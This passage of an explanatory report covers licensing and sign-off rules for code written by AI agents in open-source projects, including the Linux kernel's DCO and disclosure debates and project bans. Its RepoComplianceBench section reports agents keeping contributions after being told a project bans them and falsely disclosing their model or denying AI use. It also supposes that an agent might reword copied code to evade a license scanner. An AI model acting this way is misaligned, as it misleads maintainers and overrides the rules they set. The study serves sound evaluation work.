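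An unchecked sign-off is much harder to defend when the task is to replace a particular public program, the kind of task in which Ding and colleagues found heavy copying. Red Hat's reading of the DCO is the better one, but under it a contributor in this situation needs a scan or some other evidence before signing.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The kernel's developers adopted a rule close to Red Hat's position. Levin, a kernel developer, drafted it in a December 2025 patch titled *README*, after senior maintainers reached a consensus at that year's meeting. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, feared that instructions for AI tools would take over a file meant for humans, so Levin moved them to a separate page. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the page shipped with Linux 7.0. The maintainers had also agreed that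 purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, but Levin did not commit to enforcing any of this.

The November 2026 version of *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, forbids agents to add `Signed-off-by` lines because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

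Under these rules, an agent cannot sign off on code itself, and a person cannot sign off on an agent's code without reading it, though a maintainer may be unable to tell whether a contributor has read it. Someone who edits and reviews an agent's function can sign. The page's licensing instructions require the code to be compatible with version 2 of the GPL and to carry the right license identifiers. They would exclude a function licensed only under GPLv3, which conflicts with the kernel's license. But neither instruction helps a reviewer discover that the function came from a GPLv3 project.

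*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, a companion page in the Linux kernel documentation, applies when a tool wrote a meaningful part of a contribution, such as a new sorting function. It exempts spelling fixes, reformatting and variable renaming. Contributors should explain which tools they used and which parts the tools affected, and include the prompts or a summary of them. They must also be able to defend everything they submit.

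Under the same guidelines, a maintainer may ask how the model was trained. The answer would be directly relevant to the code's origin, but the contributor cannot know it for most commercial models.

### The short life of Assisted-by

The kernel's original rule also called for contributors to disclose AI tools in an `Assisted-by` line, which, unlike a sign-off, certifies nothing. The first documented format gave the agent and model version, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`, followed by any special analysis tools. In March 2026, a patch to the kernel documentation proposed telling contributors that they "need to acknowledge" their use of advanced coding tools and that failing to do so might hold up their work.

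By July, maintainers were arguing over whether to keep the line. *Documentation* (Stoakes, 2026) quotes two of them. Jeff Layton complained that not everyone followed the rule and that the line gave AI companies free advertising. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the project should get people to follow the rule, and that he would accept a made-up name as long as he could see that someone had used a language model.

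Hildenbrand (2026), in *Documentation*, found little value in the line that discloses model use, because he couldn't tell how the contributor had used a model even when a patch included it, or whether they had used one when it was missing. Another developer in the same Linux kernel discussion asked how much a model had to help before a contributor needed to disclose it, since a patch written from one prompt would carry the same line as a patch that someone had carefully reviewed.

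Later that month, Corbet and Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* to shorten the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before applying patches, and asked whether the change would stop that. Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily add more useful details, such as `[design, codegen, tests]`. By August the Linux kernel documentation had adopted the short format without those details.

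The line disclosing AI use remained uncommon after the change. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites figures from the news site LWN showing that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, or about 10%, carried the line. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. If the same share of changes involved AI, contributors disclosed it in only about one case in nine. This estimate is rough because contributors who use a model may not use it for every patch.

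According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), many contributors didn't know about the disclosure requirement and others deliberately ignored it. On October 8, 2026, the senior maintainers agreed to drop it, and the November documentation no longer mentions it. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and suggest explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. But the cover letter isn't normally saved in the code's Git history.

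Torvalds defended the decision by arguing that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they used. He sarcastically told a critic to give up compilers and write in assembly language. His point is fair for code quality, but the comparison with compilers fails for licensing, because a compiler translates source code that the developer supplies, while a model can produce code from a project the developer has never heard of.

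Red Hat recommends marking AI-assisted commits partly so that projects can audit them if problems arise. The kernel's first format suited that purpose best because it named the model. If researchers found that a model tended to reproduce a GPLv3 decoder, maintainers could have searched for that model's commits. The July change removed the model names, and the October decision removed the line. Because only about 10% of changes were marked, such a search would probably have missed most of the relevant code anyway.

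### What a contributor can license if nobody owns the code

Clause (a) assumes that the contributor holds some right in the code, which may not be true of an agent's output. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not currently give a user enough control to be the author of what a model produces. People can still own their creative edits, their arrangement of the material and any text of their own that remains visible in it.

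Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Because Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, the ruling doesn't settle how much human editing is enough.

On this view, the person who edits the decompression function may own the edits, but the person who submits it unread probably owns nothing. British law could give a different answer, since it treats whoever arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author. The British government has considered abolishing this provision.

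A contributor can have the right to submit code without owning it. If nobody holds the copyright, nobody can object to the code's use, and open-source projects have long included public-domain code. But the contributor can't license it. This matters little to an MIT project, which allows almost any reuse anyway, but more to a GPL project, which can't make others share their changes to code that nobody owns.

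All of this assumes that the agent wrote new code. If it reproduced a GPL function, that function already has a human author, whose permission the contributor needs. Copying the function by machine does not put the original in the public domain. A contributor who signs off because "AI output belongs to nobody" has therefore overlooked the case that causes license contamination.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argues that dropping `Assisted-by` will let companies escape the kernel's license. It quotes Copyright Office guidance that applicants should claim only the human-authored parts of a work. According to the post, if nobody can tell which parts those are, nobody can claim copyright in the kernel or enforce the GPL.

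This goes too far, because a missing disclosure does not cancel anyone's copyright, and people wrote a huge amount of kernel code before coding agents existed. A company that made the whole kernel proprietary would be copying that code too. The worry is more realistic for a new driver written mostly by an agent, where a developer who sued might have to show which lines a person wrote. The `Assisted-by` line would not have shown this either, since it covered a whole patch rather than specific lines.

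### How contributor agreements compare

Some organizations require a contributor license agreement (CLA), a signed contract that gives the organization either a license to the contribution or ownership of the copyright. Under the DCO, contributors keep their copyright and sign no separate contract.

The Apache Software Foundation's individual contributor license agreement is typical. Contributors grant copyright and patent licenses and represent that each contribution is their "original creation". That wording fits an agent's output less well than "in whole or in part" in the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Contributors can submit other people's work separately if they identify its source and license, but they can identify neither for code from a model's weights.

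The Apache agreement does have one advantage for agent-written code. Unlike the DCO, it requires contributors to notify the foundation if they later learn of facts that make their statements inaccurate. This is useful because a scanner may not find the source of a function until years after the sign-off.

A person who submits an agent's code unread may have no copyright to transfer, so an agreement that transfers ownership may transfer nothing. A signed contract might let the organization sue over a false statement, but few volunteers could pay the damages. If the agent copied GPL code, neither a contributor license agreement (CLA) nor a sign-off can give the project permission to use it, because the code's author never signed anything.

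### Evidence that could support a promise

A project could ask for evidence along with the sign-off. Much of what developers call provenance has little to do with who wrote the code.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Session record | What the agent read during the task, if the record is complete | What the model recalled from training |
| Signed build attestation | Which commit and build system produced a program | Where the code in that commit came from |
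| SPDX fields | Which license and source somebody declared | Whether the declaration is correct |
| Match report | That similar code exists elsewhere | Which copy was the source, and whether the scan missed others |

Session records are most directly relevant to retrieval, and in the chardet case they revealed reading that a similarity score could not detect. But Zhang and Sun warn against attaching raw records to pull requests. These may contain passwords, private details, copied documents and instructions that an outsider planted to mislead an agent. They may also be too long for anyone to review. Attaching them is a particular problem for projects that use the DCO, because those projects keep contributions public indefinitely.

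Zhang and Sun propose that agents condense the contributor's code, tests and session record into a package of requirements and evidence, which a person confirms. The receiving project's own agent would then write new code from the package. They designed this workflow to make review easier and have tried it only in a simulation based on seven pull requests.

It could also help with licensing, because the project would hold the session record for all the code it merged. But the project's agent might reproduce the same GPL function from its own weights. And if the package included the contributor's copy of that function, the agent's output would be a source-conditioned rewrite.

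A contributor who keeps the agent's log can also edit it. If the agent's vendor signed the log at the end of each session, a project could detect later changes, but not whether the contributor had left out a whole session.

A signed build attestation links a finished program to a particular commit and build system, which helps users detect tampering between the source code and the download. For the archive library, it would correctly confirm that the release came from the project's own repository, including the commit with the GPL function.

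SPDX, the project behind the standard license list, also defines a format for describing what software contains. Its fields can give a license for a file or a range of lines, so a maintainer could record that 40 lines came from a GPLv3 project, but only if someone knows that they did. For code of unknown origin, the format provides the value `NOASSERTION`. Using it is more honest than labeling the code MIT because the rest of the project is.

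Match reports compare the code itself with other people's code. Suppose again that one function in 1,000 is a copy, and assume that a scanner catches 70% of copies. If the scanner finds no match, the chance that a given function is a copy falls to about 3 in 10,000. For a patch of 20 functions with no matches, the chance of at least one copy falls from about 2% to 0.6%.

A clean scan and a complete session record containing no outside decoder would give a contributor much better grounds for signing off on the decompression function under clause (a) than reading the code alone. However, a function that the model reproduced from its training data and substantially reworded could still pass both checks.

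## What open-source projects ask of AI submissions and whether agents comply

A contributor signs off on code after an agent has written it. Many projects also have rules about whether and how contributors may use AI in the first place. Yang and colleagues collected 455 such rules from 102 open-source communities and sorted most of them into four kinds:

- A refuse rule bans AI-generated contributions.
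- A disclose rule requires contributors to say that they used AI.
- A verify rule requires certain checks, such as running the tests, before anyone submits the code.
- A handoff rule reserves a step for a person, such as opening the pull request.

llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, has all four. An agent that starts work there will read the refuse and handoff rules in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents. The disclose and verify rules are in the contribution guidelines and the pull-request template, where the agent may never look. QEMU's policy is a refuse rule, and the Linux kernel's requirement that a person sign off is a handoff rule.

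### Bans in Gentoo, NetBSD and Servo

The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted on April 14, 2024 to ban any content created with the help of AI language tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, quality and ethics as separate reasons. The council worried that generated code could infringe copyright and weaken Gentoo's own copyright claims, on which its copyleft licenses depend. It also worried that the tools produce plausible nonsense that takes reviewers unfair effort to check. Its ethical objections include energy and water use, harm to workers, and training on copyrighted material.

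Gentoo's council will reconsider the ban for a tool that raises none of these concerns, so a guarantee against copying would not be enough to end it. The ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself. Gentoo can still package software whose developers used AI, including an archive library that contains a GPL function.

NetBSD, an operating system, has a narrower rule. It already barred its developers from committing "tainted" code. Before committing someone else's work, they must check its license, ask whether that person is the sole author, and confirm that the author copied nothing. Since May 2024, NetBSD has also presumed that code from a language model is tainted, and nobody may commit it without written approval from the core group that leads the project (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024).

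This ban targets license contamination more directly than the other two. A person can usually say whether they copied a function, but a model cannot, so the ban presumes that generated code was copied. That is reasonable as a rule about who has to produce the evidence, although the presumption would be wrong for most functions. Even in LiCoEval, which used widely copied code, no model matched more than about 2% of them. The role-playing game Veloren has adopted similar wording without the approval procedure, according to Open Source Says No, a catalogue that listed 22 projects with bans on November 11, 2026.

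The Servo browser engine project bans AI-generated code, documentation, issues and comments, citing the burden on reviewers, correctness and security, copyright, and ethics. On copyright, it argues that models' output "often includes" copyrighted training data "verbatim". "Often" is too strong for everyday functions, but it fits some of the whole projects that Claude models rebuilt in Ding and colleagues' experiment. According to the catalogue, the ban was still in force on October 12, 2026.

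Not all of Servo's objections apply to every use of AI. After a vote to relax the policy, one of its co-authors defended it in *generative ai in servo* (2025), but considered letting contributors use machine translation to talk to each other. This would neither give reviewers more text to check nor change what goes into Servo, so it largely avoids the first two objections. The ethical problems might also be smaller. The co-author declined to comment on copyright because they were not a lawyer.

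### Conditional acceptance in Fedora, LLVM and Rust

Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, allows AI assistance. *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) reported that some people thought the draft policy too friendly to AI, while others complained that it kept Fedora from experimenting. The adopted version, last reviewed on October 24, 2025, makes contributors vouch for the quality, license compliance and usefulness of what they submit (Brooks, 2025, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*).

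Fedora contributors must also disclose AI use when a significant part of the contribution comes unchanged from a tool. This threshold works badly for licensing because someone who renames two variables in the decompression function could argue that they no longer have to disclose anything, even though the function would still be a copy.

LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, requires a "human in the loop". The policy text under review in January 2026, quoted by Kleckner (2026) in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, requires contributors to read and review everything a model generates before asking anyone else to. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. LLVM gives maintainers a standard reply to submissions they think break the policy. The reply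 asks the contributor to justify the reviewers' time and suggests making the change smaller, simpler or more useful, which would not help a maintainer who suspected that the code was copied.

Fedora and LLVM both call the contributor the author of whatever they submit. This makes the contributor responsible within the project, but a project cannot make someone an author under copyright law. The web bundler webpack also requires a human in the loop, and it makes copyright the contributor's responsibility in a separate clause.

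Five teams in the Rust programming language project adopted a policy on LLM use for its main repository in August 2026. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026), who wrote the policy, lists three problems that led to it, and copyright is not among them. A polished submission no longer shows that anyone made an effort or understood the code, reviewers are short of time, and people waste that time by pasting text to and from a model.

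### The argument over bans

The best copyright argument for a ban is that accepting AI code is hard to undo. *AI Policy*, a draft for the Python networking library Twisted, makes this argument. Courts have so far tended to find AI output uncopyrightable, but many lawyers still argue that it derives from the training data. If courts came to agree with those lawyers, Twisted could not easily remove the generated code it had accepted, which the draft describes as a possible existential risk to the project.

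The argument for starting with a ban does not depend on how often agents copy code. A project can always lift a ban later. Replacing one copied function takes an afternoon, but replacing everything agents wrote over five years might be impossible, because later code would depend on it.

However, it depends on an unlikely legal outcome. The decisions so far have mostly depended on whether particular output resembles a particular work. If all output were derivative, a project with a ban would still rely on compilers, libraries and operating systems that contain AI code. A complete record of which code came from agents would also preserve much of the same option, because the project could find and replace that code. The Linux kernel's experience suggests that few projects would get a complete record.

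Red Hat's *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, published in November 2026, favors accountability over banning tools. Under this approach, one named person answers for the contribution, whatever tools they used. Jason Brooks wrote both the article and Fedora's policy, which is an example of the approach. Wheeler's *Why trustworthy AI starts with community governance* (2026), also written for Red Hat, presents Fedora's policy as a way to balance transparency with contributors' freedom. Red Hat sells AI products, so it has an interest in projects accepting AI code.

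A good practical argument for this approach is that maintainers can see the code but not the tool used to write it. The Python library attrs admits in its *Generative AI / LLM Policy* that it can't realistically police how people write their pull requests. But accountability works better for bugs than for license violations, because careful testing and review can find bugs but rarely reveal copied code.

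The attrs policy requires that a human "unequivocally" own the copyright in every change. If the US Copyright Office is right that prompts alone do not make someone an author, nobody can meet that condition for a function that an agent wrote and nobody edited. The policy would then exclude much of the code that a ban would, even though it does not specify which tools are allowed.

### Which rules would survive without the copyright worry

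Most of these rules would stay in place even if a court ruling or a technical guarantee removed all doubt about the license status of AI output. Librecast (2026), a networking project, published a ban in November 2026 based mainly on ethical and social objections to the companies that build models and to the tools' effects on communities. The *Generative AI Policy* of elementary, which develops a Linux distribution, cites both quality and legal complications.

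| Project | Rule | Main reasons | Without the copyright worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Ban | Copyright, quality, review effort, ethics | Ban stays |
| Servo | Ban | Review effort, correctness, copyright, ethics | Ban stays |
| Librecast | Ban | Ethics and community | Ban stays |
| elementary | Ban | Quality, copyright | Ban probably stays |
| NetBSD | Approval needed | License status of the code | Rule loses its purpose |
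| QEMU | Ban with possible exceptions | License status of the code | Ban loses its stated basis |
| Twisted (draft) | Ban | Copyright for code, review effort for text | Ban on text stays, ban on code is doubtful |
| Fedora | Accountability and disclosure | Quality, license compliance, usefulness | Rule stays |
| LLVM | Human review | Review effort, value of the contribution | Rule stays |
| Rust | Limits on use | Lost signs of effort, review time | Rule stays |

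Rules that projects wrote to save reviewers' time can easily miss license contamination. The decompression function would satisfy all of LLVM's quality concerns and still put the project in breach of the GPL.

### Whether to require AI notes or forbid them

Projects that want contributors to disclose AI use differ on which uses count. The *AI Policy* of ToS;DR, a group that rates websites' terms of service, requires disclosure in every pull request that uses AI for coding, so that reviewers can set aside enough time. Linebender, a group of Rust graphics projects, exempts completions of single lines and small blocks of boilerplate. Its rule of thumb is that a completion with more than one semicolon counts as AI code.

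Linebender's rule is more useful for licensing because few one-line completions contain anything copyright protects, and because its threshold depends on what the tool wrote, not on whether someone edited it afterward. Linebender also wants the note in the pull-request description so that it ends up in the final commit message, where a maintainer could search for it years later.

Other projects want no such notes. AI Contribution Policies' *Your project, your rules* offers four ready-made policies that a project can copy. One of them, *Human Responsible* (September 2026), forbids notes about AI tools. It treats what happens on a contributor's own machine as private but requires contributors to write everything they submit. Under this policy, disclosure "does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable". Maintainers may automatically close a submission that discloses AI use, and they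 may also close one on suspicion alone.

A contributor who has used an agent therefore has a strong reason to hide it. The template requires contributors to affirm that they wrote, tested and understood their code, so an honest contributor could not submit the agent's decompression function. But it does not mention licenses or copying from other projects. If someone later found a GPL function in the code, the project would have no notes to help it find others from the same source.

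Projects also disagree in the instructions they write for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026. About 26% had an `AGENTS.md` file or its Claude equivalent, `CLAUDE.md`, in their main folder, as did 60% of the 89 most popular. Of the files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting an AI and 3.5% required it. Of the files with rules about pull-request descriptions, 5.7% required disclosing AI use and 1.9% prohibited it.

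These percentages come from a language model's labels. Zarzycki checked a sample of 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models on the broad subject less than half the time, so small differences mean little. In the files, 74% of the instructions came without a reason. Some projects may forbid AI credits only to keep commit messages short or to avoid advertising a vendor. Projects more often forbid a credit in the commit history, where it would be most useful for tracing copied code.

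### How agents behaved in RepoComplianceBench

Yang and colleagues used their collection of rules to build RepoComplianceBench, published in July 2026. They scanned about 16,200 recently closed issues for simple, self-contained bugs in repositories that had the relevant AI rule before the fix. Of the 257 issues that qualified, they used 106, from 49 repositories. Each agent received the issue and the pre-fix repository, and had to produce commits and a pull-request description.

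The researchers tested four agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first worked unaided. In other runs, the researchers added to `AGENTS.md` either a one-sentence reminder that the repository had an AI policy or the exact text of the rule. When an unaided run broke a rule, they also sent the agent one message that named the clause and asked it to correct its submission.

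The scoring was strict for some rules and lenient for others. A refusal counted only if the agent said it was declining because of the project's policy, so just failing to fix the bug earned no credit. For disclosure, the agent had to correctly name the company that made its model. For verification, running at least one of the required checks was enough. A handoff counted if the agent left the reserved step to a person.

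| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | After feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | After feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
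| | Rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | After feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Handoff | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | After feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the 347 unaided runs where the rule was not in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened the file containing it only 12 times. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had not opened that file. The unaided scores for disclosure and verification therefore reflect each agent's default behavior more than any attempt to comply.

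Telling agents the rule improved disclosure, except for DeepSeek. It did almost nothing for verification, where only the feedback message made a difference. So a project that wants agents to run a check should have a way to detect when the check is missing and request it, rather than rely on a line in `AGENTS.md`.

Most agents kept their contributions even after a message quoted the ban and asked them to withdraw, so ignorance can't explain the results for bans. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents will add a step to finished work but resist undoing it, perhaps because training rewards them for completing tasks.

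Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their pull requests as Claude, which is why feedback raised GPT-5.3-Codex's disclosure rate to only 55%. In other runs, an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. The researchers point out that the software that runs the model already has the model's name and could insert it automatically.

Most cells in this table contain only 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs may be chance, and zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. Handoff had only nine or ten runs per agent, which raises that limit to about 34%. All four models also have newer successors, which may behave differently. In this test the strongest model was among the least likely to withdraw, so greater skill alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

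The researchers treated the commits and description as a submission, but these also stayed in a sandbox and never reached a real project. A ban does not stop anyone from fixing a bug in their own copy, and a person might still read the policy and decide not to send the patch. The 0% refusal rate without help is therefore a somewhat harsh measure of the agents' compliance. The results after feedback are harder to excuse, because by then the agents knew the patch was meant for a project that did not want it.

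### Whether projects can detect undisclosed agents

If agents don't refuse and contributors don't disclose, a project that bans AI code has to detect it. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, using 41 features of the code, commit messages and descriptions. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with how many cases it finds, was 97.2%.

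That figure measures how well the classifier tells the five agents apart. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the classifier to flag AI contributions, but the study included no pull requests by people. The classifier would have to attribute a human-written pull request to one of the five agents.

The 97.2% score overstates how well the classifier works even for telling agents apart, because Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognize. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, and averaging the five agents' scores equally would give about 89%. The most informative feature was how often commit messages ran over several lines, which no longer helps identify the agent when contributors write their own commit messages.

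Ghaleb cites earlier work that distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code with 93% accuracy. Suppose a detector is 93% accurate on both agent and human submissions, and one in ten submissions to a project with a ban comes from an agent. Of 1,000 submissions, it would correctly flag 93 of the 100 from agents and wrongly flag 63 of the 900 from people, so about 40% of the flagged submissions would be from people. Under the *Human Responsible* template, maintainers could close all 156 flagged submissions without explanation.

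Agent contributions can be identified more reliably when the agent leaves traces in the repository. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: dedicated bot accounts, text in commit messages, tags in authors' names, and configuration files. In data up to late 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Only 3.3% came from its bot account. Nearly all the others had a commit-message line crediting Claude, which a contributor can delete or switch off.

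Other agents left almost no trace in the commit history. GitHub Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects in an earlier snapshot, but traces of Copilot appeared in fewer than 0.5% of commits. A separate catalogue lists 814,522 pull requests from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute the difference to squash merging, in which a maintainer combines all of a pull request's commits into one and the agent's name is lost. An unknown number of commits left no trace, so these counts are lower limits.

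Contributors can therefore easily hide their use of an agent, and some projects accidentally erase the evidence. Detection mainly identifies contributors who don't try to hide it.

### What each kind of rule can do about copied code

A ban reduces the number of agent-written functions that reach a project, even if agents ignore it, because some people will obey. If one in 1,000 of these functions is a copy, a project that merges 2,000 of them has an 86% chance of containing at least one copy. If the ban kept out four fifths of them, which is only a guess, the chance would fall to 33%. The remaining 400 would probably carry no label, since their contributors had a reason not to mention the agent.

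If the same project accepted all 2,000 functions and ran a snippet scanner that caught 70% of copies, the chance would be about 45%. With both the ban and the scanner, it would be about 11%. The project would have to scan every contribution, because it can't tell which ones came from agents, but this would also catch some of the code that people copy by hand.

This makes verify rules the most promising kind for licensing, provided that the required checks include a license scan. An agent can run a scanner like any other check, and in RepoComplianceBench all four agents ran required checks in at least 90% of cases after feedback. However, the study did not test license scans, and an agent might respond to a match by rewording the function until the scanner no longer flags it, leaving the project with a disguised copy. A safer approach is for the project to run the scan on its own servers and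 have a person review any match before the agent changes the code.

Disclosure can help a project find a particular model's commits later and scan them again, although it does not prevent copying. The search works only if the note names the right model and stays in the commit message. Notes that coding tools insert automatically would be more dependable than notes the model writes, and maintainers who squash commits would need to copy the notes into the combined commit's message.

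How well handoff rules work depends on the information the project gives the reviewer. A hosting site can block a merge until someone approves it, so enforcing the approval doesn't require the agent's cooperation. But to recognize copied code, the reviewer needs more than the code itself, such as the scanner's report and the session record, including any matches GitHub's agent logged there.
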